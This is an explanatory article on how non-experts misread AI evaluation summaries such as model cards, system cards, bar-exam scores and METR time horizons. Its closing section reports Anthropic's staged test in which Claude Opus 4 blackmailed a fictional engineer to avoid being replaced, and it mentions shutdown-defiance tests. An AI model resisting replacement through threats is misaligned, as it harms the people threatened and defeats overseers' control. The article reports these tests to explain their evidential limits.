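# What non-experts conclude from published AI evaluation summaries

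## Evaluation summaries, their readers and what counts as a misreading

An evaluation summary is a short published account of the tests run on an artificial intelligence (AI) system and their results. These tests, which researchers call evaluations, are structured trials of what a system can do, what it tends to do and what it does badly. A developer might send a chatbot thousands of dangerous requests and count the refusals, or give it programming problems and count the correct solutions. Few people outside the field read the full records. Journalists, procurement officers, policymakers and the public usually read a summary, or somebody else's account of one, and use it to decide whether to buy the system, restrict it or let a child use it. Some end up more reassured or more frightened than the tests justify.

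### Four kinds of document

The model card is the oldest form of evaluation summary in common use. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page record with each trained model, giving its intended uses, its limits and its test results broken down by groups such as age, sex and skin type. The paper responded to findings that commercial image-analysis systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. It named policymakers, organisations buying models and people affected by them among the cards' intended readers.

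A product usually contains more than one model, along with filters, instructions and an interface. For that reason, Meta published a prototype "system card" in 2022 that explained how Instagram ranks its feed (Samadi, 2026, *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*). OpenAI then used the name for its safety report on GPT-4. The term now usually means the long document that a developer issues when it releases a major system, though Google DeepMind puts much of the same material into documents it calls model cards.

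| Document | Author | Main readers | Usual length | Usual contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The model's developer | People choosing or building on a model; also buyers and policymakers | One to two pages as first proposed, now sometimes far longer | Version, intended and excluded uses, test data, results by group, caveats |
| System card | The developer releasing the system | Researchers, regulators, journalists, business customers | Often over 100 pages, opening with a short summary | Capability and safety tests, safeguards, judgement of remaining risk, reasons for release |
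| Audit summary | An outside examiner, or the examined company drawing on the examiner's report | Customers, investors, regulators | A few pages | Scope, criteria, findings or opinion |
| Assurance label | A certifier or rating body | Buyers and the public | A symbol, a grade or a one-page certificate | The standard applied, what the mark covers, sometimes an expiry date |

Vendor fact sheets, which sellers fill in for public buyers, belong to the same family.

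System cards have grown so long that even specialists read them selectively. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 opens with a four-page summary, and its contents list runs to page 210. Its predecessor in June had 319 pages, and a blogger who goes through each new card admits in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card* to skipping parts. Model cards are shorter but no easier for outsiders. For *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people, ten of them experts and the rest analysts without formal training in machine learning. One expert thought the standard card resembled an academic paper's summary, and another said lay readers would stumble over terms such as "precision" and "recall".

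Who wrote a summary matters as much as how long it is. Developers write model cards and system cards about their own products, and Anthropic states that it ran most of the evaluations in its September card in-house. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, an article from the AI Research Center, therefore treats a model card as a disclosure, not a certification. Outsiders can check only some of what a developer discloses. The Norwegian research institute Simula examined the June card and found that outsiders have no way to reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* is itself a short article drawn from a longer report, so its readers also rely on someone's choice of what to include.

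### From a test to a reader's conclusion

An evaluation result passes through several people before it reaches a reader. A tester gives the system a task and records the result. The developer makes a claim based on the result, adds safeguards to the product, and judges how much risk remains. A journalist or sales team then writes a shorter version, and the reader draws a conclusion from that.

Pip is an invented chatbot whose developer wants to sell it to schools. The developer's staff write 100 requests for harmful help, each a single message in English, and send them to Pip. It refuses 97.

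That result is sound for those 100 messages. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a score also holds for new cases of the same kind if the test items played no part in building the model, are independent draws from one population, and are numerous enough. If Pip's test met these conditions, the true refusal rate would probably be between about 91.5 and 99 percent. The test does not meet them, because the messages are a sample of what adults at an AI company imagine a harmful request to be, and no pupil contributed any.

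On its safety page, the developer nevertheless states that "Pip reliably refuses harmful requests". A test of 100 blunt messages doesn't support that claim about harmful requests of every kind, including those that a teenager spreads over forty messages and rewords after each refusal. Results on single messages and longer exchanges can differ. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor in longer exchanges.

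Next the developer adds a filter and a set of instructions for pupils' accounts and advertises "extra protection for under-18s", but nobody reruns the test with these switched on. The finished product may well be safer than the tested model. Anthropic, for example, reports that the safety instructions on its public website, claude.ai, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. But a school might equally use Pip through another company's homework app that lacks the filter. The figure of 97 doesn't describe either version. Similarly, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on challenging harmful requests for the model without the product's outer safeguards, as OpenAI states beside the figures.

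Sellers of legal research software similarly inferred a result from the design of a safeguard. They advertised their tools as free of hallucinations, meaning invented content, because the tools look up documents before answering. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that researchers later measured hallucinations on more than 17 percent of queries.

Pip's release committee then judges the remaining risk to pupils "low". It cannot reach that judgement from a refusal rate alone. It would also need to know how often pupils make such requests and what the three failures contained, since a crude joke and instructions for an overdose each count as one failure. If pupils sent 2,000 such requests a year and Pip failed at the same rate, it would answer about 60 of them. Risk judgements can also change for reasons other than test scores. In its September card, Anthropic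 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour at odds with what a model's makers intend, as "low", having earlier judged it "very low". The reason, which Anthropic had already discussed in an August risk report, was greater uncertainty after disclosures about incidents in cybersecurity testing.

The sales leaflet shortens this to "97% safe", leaving out the size of the test and the fact that every request in it was harmful. A newspaper could leave out the same facts and mislead in the opposite direction by reporting that Pip gives pupils dangerous answers 3 percent of the time. If one pupil message in a thousand were a harmful request, a 3 percent failure rate on those requests would mean three dangerous answers per 100,000 messages.

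A procurement officer reads the leaflet and concludes that Pip is safe for schools. Her conclusion covers three things the developer didn't test: the accuracy of Pip's history answers, its handling of pupils' personal data, and its effect on a lonely thirteen-year-old who talks to it every night.

Separate studies of each step would not necessarily repair the chain. Reynolds puts the difficulty in a formula:

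Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Two inferences may each have enough support for their intended use, but the inference that combines them may not, because what one study establishes may differ from what the next assumes. For example, a good study of Pip's bare refusals and another of the filter's performance on adults' messages would leave the question about pupils open.

### Where a misreading starts

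The warranted conclusion is the strongest one that the published evidence supports. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a procedure from psychological testing that can identify it. The steps are to state the intended inference, list the conditions it needs, gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. Applied to "safe for schools", the procedure gives a conclusion like "Pip's underlying model refuses most blunt harmful requests of the kind its developer's staff thought of, and its behaviour with pupils is unknown". Even if Pip is safe for schools, the officer's conclusion goes beyond her evidence and is right only by luck.

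Over-reading means concluding more than the evidence supports. It is false reassurance when the reader thinks the system is safer or better than the evidence shows, and false alarm when the reader thinks it is more dangerous. Overstated assurance is a fault in the document, whose wording goes further than its evidence.

Telling these apart takes care because an accurate sentence can still mislead readers. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) separates the literal claim on the page from the stronger claim that a title, framing or press release suggests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the seven-point public summary of the GPT-6 Astra card, includes the claim that the model "applies age-appropriate safety boundaries more consistently for users under 18". The full card supports this as a comparison with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also includes a warning against treating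 the under-18 scores as estimates of how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use, which the overview omits. OpenAI's sentence is not overstated assurance. A head teacher who took it to mean that the model rarely fails with teenagers would be over-reading, although the missing warning would have made that mistake easier.

A writer's simple mistakes can also mislead readers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, and two days later the company corrected several figures that were labelled Mythos instead of Fable. The two versions differ in their safeguards, so anyone who read those figures before the correction could have attributed a result to the wrong version through no fault of their own.

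Intermediaries add distortions or pass on those they receive. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an analysis of academic papers that evaluate AI, estimated that 52.5 percent of their abstracts generalise from the models tested to "AI" as a whole. It sketches how a newspaper might turn such an abstract into "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and how a doctor who saw both might stop believing that any language model can diagnose. The doctor's inference would be reasonable given the abstract, because the scientists overstated the scope there and the newspaper repeated it.

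A reader's wrong belief is weak evidence that the reader reasoned badly. It can come from a summary that claims too much, an intermediary who distorts a fair summary, or a reader who infers too much from an accurate text. All three happened in Pip's case. Each cause needs a different remedy, and teaching procurement officers statistics will not help if the leaflet is wrong.

### Comprehension, trust and reliance

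Researchers who study readers measure at least three outcomes. Comprehension is understanding what a summary contains, for instance that all 100 requests were harmful. Trust is the belief that the system is good. Reliance is acting on that belief, by signing the contract or leaving pupils alone with Pip.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, a position paper on explainable AI, argue that studies often confuse trust with reliance. They discuss one experiment that measured trust by how often people followed a machine's prediction and another that measured it with a questionnaire. In an older experiment with automated decision aids, participants rated some aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. A survey showing that a label raises confidence therefore doesn't show whether the label changes what people buy.

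Better comprehension can come with lower trust. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports an experiment with visual displays of biased models, in which one version showed the strength and direction of each input's effect on the model's output. That version raised comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations and lowered trust by 0.26. Because the models were biased, the fall in trust was appropriate, but it would have counted as a failure if higher trust had been the measure of success.

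Self-reports also can't show whether an explanation taught people something or merely sounded helpful. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model increased people's trust in an AI system and their sense of understanding its decisions, and the gain in felt understanding accounted for the gain in trust. The study measured perceived understanding, so the same pattern would appear in either case.

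A summary that reports good evidence ought to raise trust, so a rise in trust is not in itself a sign of misreading. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) distinguishes warranted from unwarranted trust. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes the usual test of the difference, which is to change how trustworthy a system is and watch whether people's reliance changes too. For summaries, the test would vary the evidence instead. If readers trust Pip equally after a careful test and after a flimsy one, their trust does not depend on the evidence, and at least some of them are misreading. Jacovi et al. add that trust always concerns a particular commitment, which has to be explicit. Trusting Pip to refuse to explain how to make a weapon is different from trusting it to get the French Revolution right.

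### An experiment that would show a misreading

Such an experiment would keep the system fixed and vary the summary. Every participant reads about Pip, and every summary gives a refusal rate of 97 percent. In the weak version, the developer's staff wrote 100 single messages and tested the bare model. In the strong version, an outside laboratory tested the finished product on 5,000 conversations sampled from real use by pupils, which would narrow the statistical uncertainty to about half a percentage point either way. Each version has a cautious and a bold wording, making four summaries. A further group reads nothing about the tests, so that the researchers can measure the opinions people already hold about chatbots.

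Before participants see the material, a panel of specialists agrees on the conclusion each body of evidence warrants and places it on a scale from 0 ("nothing follows about pupils") to 10 ("fit for unsupervised use in schools"). Participants then answer factual questions about the test, place their own conclusion on the same scale, rate their trust, and make a decision with something at stake, such as a bonus that shrinks if Pip later performs badly. The stake is needed because, on Jacovi and Miller's account, trust exists only where a person has something to lose.

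Over-reading is the difference between a participant's conclusion and the panel's. It is positive for false reassurance and negative for false alarm. Researchers should count the two separately, since they could average to near zero even if half the readers erred in each direction. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) lists neglect of under-trust among the weaknesses of existing studies, so false alarm is more likely to go unmeasured than false reassurance.

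Suppose the panel puts the weak evidence at 3 and the strong evidence at 7. Readers who answer 7 to both summaries match the panel on the strong one but ignore the change in evidence. Readers who answer 5 and 9 respond fully to the change but conclude too much both times. An experiment with only one summary would not show whether readers respond to the evidence. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) uses an established term, resolution, for how far trust moves when a system's capability changes. The equivalent for summaries would be the change in readers' answers divided by the change in the panel's, which is 0 for the first group and 1 for the second.

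Because the cautious and bold wordings rest on the same evidence, any difference in what readers conclude from them is a response to phrasing alone. Adding a group that reads only a news article based on the summary would measure how much the article changes readers' conclusions. Few experiments on system cards appear to use this design, and the studies of trust and explanation described above come from a neighbouring field, in which people judge a system or its outputs directly. The panel is the weakest part of the design, because specialists may disagree about what can be concluded from 5,000 conversations. If they do, the fair benchmark is a range, and only readers whose conclusions fall outside it have misread the summary.

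## From a test score to a claim about ability

When a developer reports that its system scored 82 percent on a test, most readers want to know whether the system can mark essays, draft contracts or answer patients' questions, and they take the score as a sign that it can. That inference assumes that the test measures the ability the job needs, that the testers ran the system in the set-up the buyer will use, and that the margin over a rival or a pass mark exceeds the noise in the score. Readers who have only the headline figure can rarely check any of these assumptions.

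The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) summarises a review of 445 benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. About half tried to measure abstract qualities such as reasoning or harmlessness without clearly defining them. Only 16 percent of the studies used statistical methods when comparing models. As an example of an unsupported claim, the reviewers describe a model that gains a reputation for doctor-level expertise because it does well on multiple-choice questions from medical exams. A model can also look worse than it is, they note, if it solves a logic puzzle but fails the test because the answer had to be in an awkward format.

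The statistics are not difficult. Suppose one chatbot answers 82 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 78. If the questions are a random sample of those the examiners could have asked, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 100 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 100) ≈ 0.056

or 5.6 points. A 95 percent interval for the true gap then runs from about −7 to +15 points, so the chatbot with the lower score could easily be the better one. With 2,000 questions the interval would be roughly 1.5 to 6.5 points, and a buyer could reasonably call the first chatbot better at questions of that sort. Giving both systems the same questions usually narrows the interval, but somebody still has to calculate and publish it.

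### The bar exam percentile

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-4 had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Examination with a score in the top 10 percent of test takers. Many American states use the exam to license lawyers. Eric Martínez re-examined the result in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024) and thought it was perhaps the model's most widely touted ability at launch.

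A percentile depends on who else sat the exam. GPT-4's reported bar exam score of 298 out of 400 is close to the 90th percentile on conversions from the February sittings in Illinois. Many people who sit in February are retaking the exam after failing in July, and they score well below the usual candidate. Data from a July sitting put GPT-4 below the 69th percentile. Martínez estimated that it stood at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates and about the 48th among those who passed. On the essays alone, which look more like a lawyer's work than the multiple-choice questions do, he estimated about the 42nd percentile among first-time candidates and about the 15th among those who passed. He reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the essays had been marked.

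So a reader who took "top 10 percent" to mean "better than nine lawyers in ten" was wrong, mostly because of the published comparison. Inferring skill in legal practice from the exam would have been unreliable whatever the percentile. A person who passes the bar has usually spent three years in law school, so an employer can guess that they have abilities the exam never tests, such as interviewing a client. There was no similar basis for that guess about GPT-4, which had not had the same training. The model is now long out of date, but developers still report exam results.

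### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI systems, scores models in units of human working time. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The self-contained tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, times them on the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It then runs the AI system on each task six times.

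The results go into a logistic curve, which turns task length into a chance of success:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds and t is the time the task takes a human. A higher α means a more capable model, and β sets how fast success falls each time the task length doubles. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

In December 2025 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the horizon at 80 percent success was only 27 minutes. A logistic curve through those two points has a slope of β ≈ 0.41, which implies success on about 71 percent of one-hour tasks and about 43 percent of eight-hour tasks.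 Success declines gradually with task length, so the model fails many tasks shorter than 4 hours 49 minutes and completes many longer ones.

The curve is least trustworthy at its ends. Extended to 99 percent reliability, it would give Opus 4.5 a horizon of about seven seconds, but that figure comes from the formula and is little evidence of the model's ability. A main author of METR's original paper estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. He also warns that a two-parameter curve can't fit its top and bottom separately, so a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80 percent horizon.

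METR calculated the interval by repeatedly redrawing the set of tasks and refitting the curve. The interval is wide because the set had few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimate for Opus 4.5 became 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. Estimates for other models changed much more. The estimate rose 55 percent for GPT-5 and fell 57 percent for one early version of GPT-4, although neither model had changed. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimated times for the others.

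The same release provides rare evidence on the set-up assumption, because METR also changed the software it runs models in. On the old tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 with the new, and OpenAI's o3 dropped from 94 minutes to 78. Both scored significantly better with the old software, while three other models showed no significant difference. On the enlarged suite, the choice of software made little difference. A buyer who runs a model in other software has no such comparison to consult, and many summaries omit the test settings.

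In December 2025, the evidence supported the conclusion that Opus 4.5's success rate on self-contained, automatically scored technical tasks like METR's fell to about 50% somewhere between two-hour and twenty-hour tasks.

### What people read into the hours

METR plots its horizons against the models' release dates, and that graph has spread much more widely than the method behind it. In January 2026 the same METR author published a list of common misreadings. He explained that the hours are the human labour a task would need, but people mistake them for the time an AI system can work alone. Models usually finish much faster than people do. He also meant the error bars to be taken seriously, and could not say whether Opus 4.5's "true" horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. It therefore makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent above the last one.

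The hours also don't transfer between kinds of work. METR found horizons in mathematics fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. The author estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Even among paid programming jobs, hours can fail to predict a model's success. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance job, which should rise with the hours involved, did not correlate with a model's success on it, and the author could not explain why.

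Popular accounts tend to drop one of these qualifications at a time. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) told listeners that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months, which turns a doubling of task length on technical work into a doubling of quality in general. *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (Thompson, 2026) opens by reporting that Anthropic's latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could complete computing tasks that take people more than 14 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) begins with a similar list, which includes the same model's ability to complete 12-hour tasks. Neither opening mentions the 50 percent success rate, although both writers aim to explain the graph's limits. The Decoder included "some tasks" in its headline and both success rates in its first paragraphs,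 so a short account can keep these qualifications.

Leaving out the 50 percent matters most to someone planning to hand over work. If a job consists of three independent tasks, each at the model's 50 percent horizon, the chance that all three succeed is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

or one in eight. At the 80 percent horizon it is 0.8³, about 51 percent. For an even chance of getting through three tasks in a row with Opus 4.5, then, each should take a person about 27 minutes, not five hours.

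But it is a strong assumption that repeated attempts at a task are independent. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a firm needs the same task done three times, and the model succeeds half the time on tasks in the mixed group. The chance of three successes is then 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/8, or 37.5 percent, and the chance of three failures is the same. Retrying would help less than a reader would expect from "succeeds half the time", but the firm would learn more from a short trial, since the model can probably repeat a task it has just done.

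The METR author concludes that a horizon of X hours does not mean people can delegate tasks shorter than X. Some work is worth automating only at 98 percent reliability or better, especially where errors are hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work automated, because a system that needs human help less often may fail in more complicated ways when it does need help.

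MIT Technology Review published an article about the confusion in February 2026, *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*. Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, told the magazine that people were "reading too much into the graph", a remark that Thompson repeats. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who studies AI evaluation and accountability, questioned the scale, since a task that takes longer is not necessarily harder. METR recommended the article as "particularly nuanced" in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The paper behind the graph was fairly careful from the start. Marcus's hostile commentary, *The latest AI scaling graph*, grants that METR did not extend its findings to tasks in general and blames social media posts for that leap.

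Somebody who wrongly believes that AI can now do any five-hour job may fear for their livelihood, while a manager with the same belief may give the model a project that it will botch.

### The level and the trend

The graph's critics disagree about how much it still shows, given these problems. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks it shows almost nothing. He calculates that for the largest part of its original suite, METR had about three successful timings per task, from engineers it found mainly through its staff's professional network. METR paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed, and Witkin argues that the average participant still earned more by going slowly. In a separate comparison, METR's own engineers, working on code they maintained, were 5 to 18 times faster than the hired engineers. If the human times are too long, the time horizons are too long as well. And because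 METR treated the human times as fixed when it calculated its confidence intervals, the intervals don't include any error in those times.

METR has partial answers. It defines a two-hour task as one that a newcomer, such as a new hire or a freelancer, could finish in two hours. Under that definition, the faster engineers' times aren't evidence of an error, though anyone who pictures two hours of an experienced colleague's work is reading too much into the result. The METR author adds that leaving failed attempts out of the averages makes tasks look shorter than they are, which lowers the estimated horizons.

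ErnestScribbler (2026) quantified the dispute in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. This widened the intervals around individual models by 14 percent. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which would put Opus 4.5's horizon anywhere from about two to eleven hours before any other uncertainty. But the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

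That result supports the METR author's view that the slope always mattered more than any one model's figure, and counts against Witkin's claim that the graph permits no meaningful conclusions. It does not rule out Witkin's suspicion that experts would shorten the long tasks much more than the short ones, which would flatten the growth curve. ErnestScribbler could not test for a related bias, that stronger engineers may have worked on the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data.

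Even when the slope is reliable, equal steps on the graph are not equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's curve is based on the assumption that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The two statisticians instead estimated the shape of that relation from the data, and their version predicted success on held-out tasks better. They found a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are barely harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their finding also bears on Raji's objection, because human time is a good guide to difficulty for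 AI over the whole range but not within that stretch.

### Past the end of the scale

METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the limit of its ability, and few of its tasks are still too hard for the best models. For Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5 hours to 66. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate from about 14 and a half hours to about 8 or 20. METR first announced an estimate of more than 14 hours, then corrected a mistake in its curve fitting on 3 March 2026. Lee's April article gave the estimate as 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

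In June METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and reported that it could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. It still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement partly on evidence other than the scores, including the model's poor choices on an open-ended research task and some information from Anthropic. The missing upper bound reflects a limit of the tests, and a reader who takes it to mean that the model has no limits is mistaken.

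*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest estimates, published on 20 November 2026. The new suite contains much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which condenses another MIT Technology Review article, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. However, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

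The condensed article adds a small distortion by giving the doubling time in METR's original graph as four months. The original figure was about seven months, and four is close to the faster rate that METR calculated in January for models released since 2023. A reader who knew the seven-month figure could conclude that progress had been much faster all along.

### Index scores and real work

Since METR's own scale has become unreliable at the top, some forecasters extend it with scores from other benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such extensions with figures that OpenAI and Google published on the work their own staff give to AI. At 80 percent success, the projected horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal one and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the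 more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite. The projections add a second inference to METR's measurements. Naam's ratios are evidence against those projections, but they don't show that METR mismeasured the tasks it ran. A hurried reader might conclude otherwise from the title.

The projections start from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into one score for each model. The index can include so many benchmarks because it doesn't tie a model's score to an outside measure such as human time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that this also makes the score harder to interpret.

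Two models with the same score on such an index may not be equally good at a particular job. One could owe its score mainly to mathematics and the other to programming, and the employer may need neither. An employer who read the index as a ranking of workers would treat the two models as interchangeable. To compare them for a particular job, an employer needs to try them on a sample of the work.

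### How lay people generalise from AI performance

Headlines and social media posts show that misreadings occur, but not how common they are. No experiment appears to have tested what readers conclude from a time horizon. Researchers have studied the simpler case in which people learn how accurate a model is and then decide whether to follow it. In a series of these experiments, Yin and colleagues (2019) found that lay people's trust in a model is affected by both its stated accuracy on data kept aside for testing and the accuracy they observe.

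Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the comparison and added the model's stated confidence in each prediction. They recruited 1,224 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. For each of 40 profiles from real speed-dating events, workers guessed whether one person wanted to see the other again, saw a model's prediction, and gave a final answer, with a possible one-dollar bonus for being right. The researchers told some workers that the model had been 60 percent accurate on a large data set and told others 90 percent. They also varied whether the model was confident and whether it was right on 55 or 95 percent of the first 20 profiles, a figure workers learned only after finishing those 20.

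Among workers whose model was actually right 55 percent of the time, those told 60 percent and those told 90 percent saw identical predictions, so any difference between the two groups over the first 20 profiles came from the stated figure. The table gives the effect of stating 90 percent instead of 60, and Cohen's d expresses that effect in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Change | Cohen's d (95% interval) |
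|---|---|---|
| Belief that the model's predictions were correct | +2.7 points | 0.26 (0.09 to 0.42) |
| Final answers that agreed with the model | +2.9 points | 0.17 (0.02 to 0.34) |
| Switches to the model's answer after disagreeing | +5.5 points | 0.17 (0.01 to 0.34) |
| Self-reported trust | +7.7 percent | 0.37 (0.20 to 0.53) |

All four outcomes moved slightly in the direction of the score. A 30-point rise in stated accuracy raised the workers' belief in the predictions by less than 3 points. If they had taken the figure as the chance that each prediction was right, their belief would have risen by about 30 points. Giving the figure so little weight protected them here, since the model was performing at 55 percent. If a stated accuracy of 90 percent had been sound, the same weak response would also have been a misreading, because the workers would have trusted the model too little.

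In the same group, high confidence scores raised belief in the model's predictions by 7.2 points (Cohen's d = 0.72), but had no detectable effect on self-reported trust and only a doubtful one on whether workers followed the model. Researchers would have ranked confidence above stated accuracy if they had measured only belief, and below it if they had measured only trust or behaviour.

After workers learned how the model had done on the first 20 profiles, that observed accuracy generally had the larger effect on trust. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that relying so heavily on 20 cases may be irrational, but it is easy to defend when the gap between advertised and observed accuracy is this wide. Eleven correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy between about 34 and 74 percent, which rules out the advertised 90. If the observed accuracy had been 80 percent, 20 cases would have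 been too few to rule out 90, and the experiment doesn't show whether people would have noticed. The experiment also used a low-stakes guessing game and a one-sentence score, which is very different from a procurement officer reading a system card.

Other researchers have asked how people generalise from one kind of task to another, which is closer to the step from test to job. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 judgements, across 79 tasks, in which people saw what a model had got right or wrong and predicted where else it would succeed. The predictions were consistent enough for a language model to learn, but the models' actual performance did not follow the same patterns. Where mistakes have serious consequences, a higher score can therefore lead to worse decisions. Good answers from a more capable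 model such as GPT-4 made people trust it in the wrong places, so it could do worse than a weaker model on the questions they chose to give it.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that the mismatch arises because people assume tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for machines. A person who can solve a hard problem can normally solve an easy one, so people take an AI's success on a task that is hard for humans as strong evidence of general ability, and its failure on an easy one as strong evidence against it. In their laboratory experiments, this habit distorted people's beliefs about AI and could lead them to adopt it when they shouldn't, or reject it when it would have helped. In a field experiment with a parenting-advice chatbot, potential users lost trust after unhelpful answers that looked unlike what a person would say, even though other answers were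 just as unhelpful.

The bar exam fits the first half of that pattern: it is hard for people, so GPT-4's pass seemed to be strong evidence of ability. Readers could make the same projection from METR's hours, which rank tasks by how long people need. A reader who learns that a model can sometimes do a five-hour programming task will naturally assume that it can do a five-minute errand. The same METR author's estimate of two minutes for making coffee is a good reason to doubt that assumption.

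## From a staged test to a headline about behaviour

To find out whether a system could do something that nobody has yet seen it do, evaluators often invent a situation, put the system in it and record what happens. A reader might conclude from the result that the system can do this when testers push it to, that it tends to do it in ordinary use, or that it has already done it to somebody. One run of the test can establish the first, but the second requires a sample of ordinary use and the third requires a real event.

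People who track AI harms make a similar distinction. The OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025), an AI-generated entry on staged shutdown and blackmail tests, classes the tests as a "hazard" rather than an "incident" because harm was plausible but had not happened.

Some arithmetic shows how far a staged result is from a tendency. Write S for a situation like the one in the test and B for the bad behaviour. Then

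P(B) = P(S) × P(B | S) + P(not S) × P(B | not S)

The test estimates only P(B | S), and even that estimate assumes that the system behaves in the staged situation as it would in a real one. Suppose the estimate is 84 percent. If one deployment in a thousand ever resembled the test, the first term would come to 840 cases per million deployments, but if only one in a million did, it would come to less than one. The test result doesn't help a reader choose between those two figures.

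### The blackmail test

The 84 percent figure comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a 120-page document released with the model on 22 May 2025. Anthropic's staff asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work, they told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

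The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84 percent of test runs even when the emails said that its replacement was more capable and shared its values, and more often when they implied that the replacement's values differed. The testers had left it only two choices, blackmailing the engineer or accepting replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

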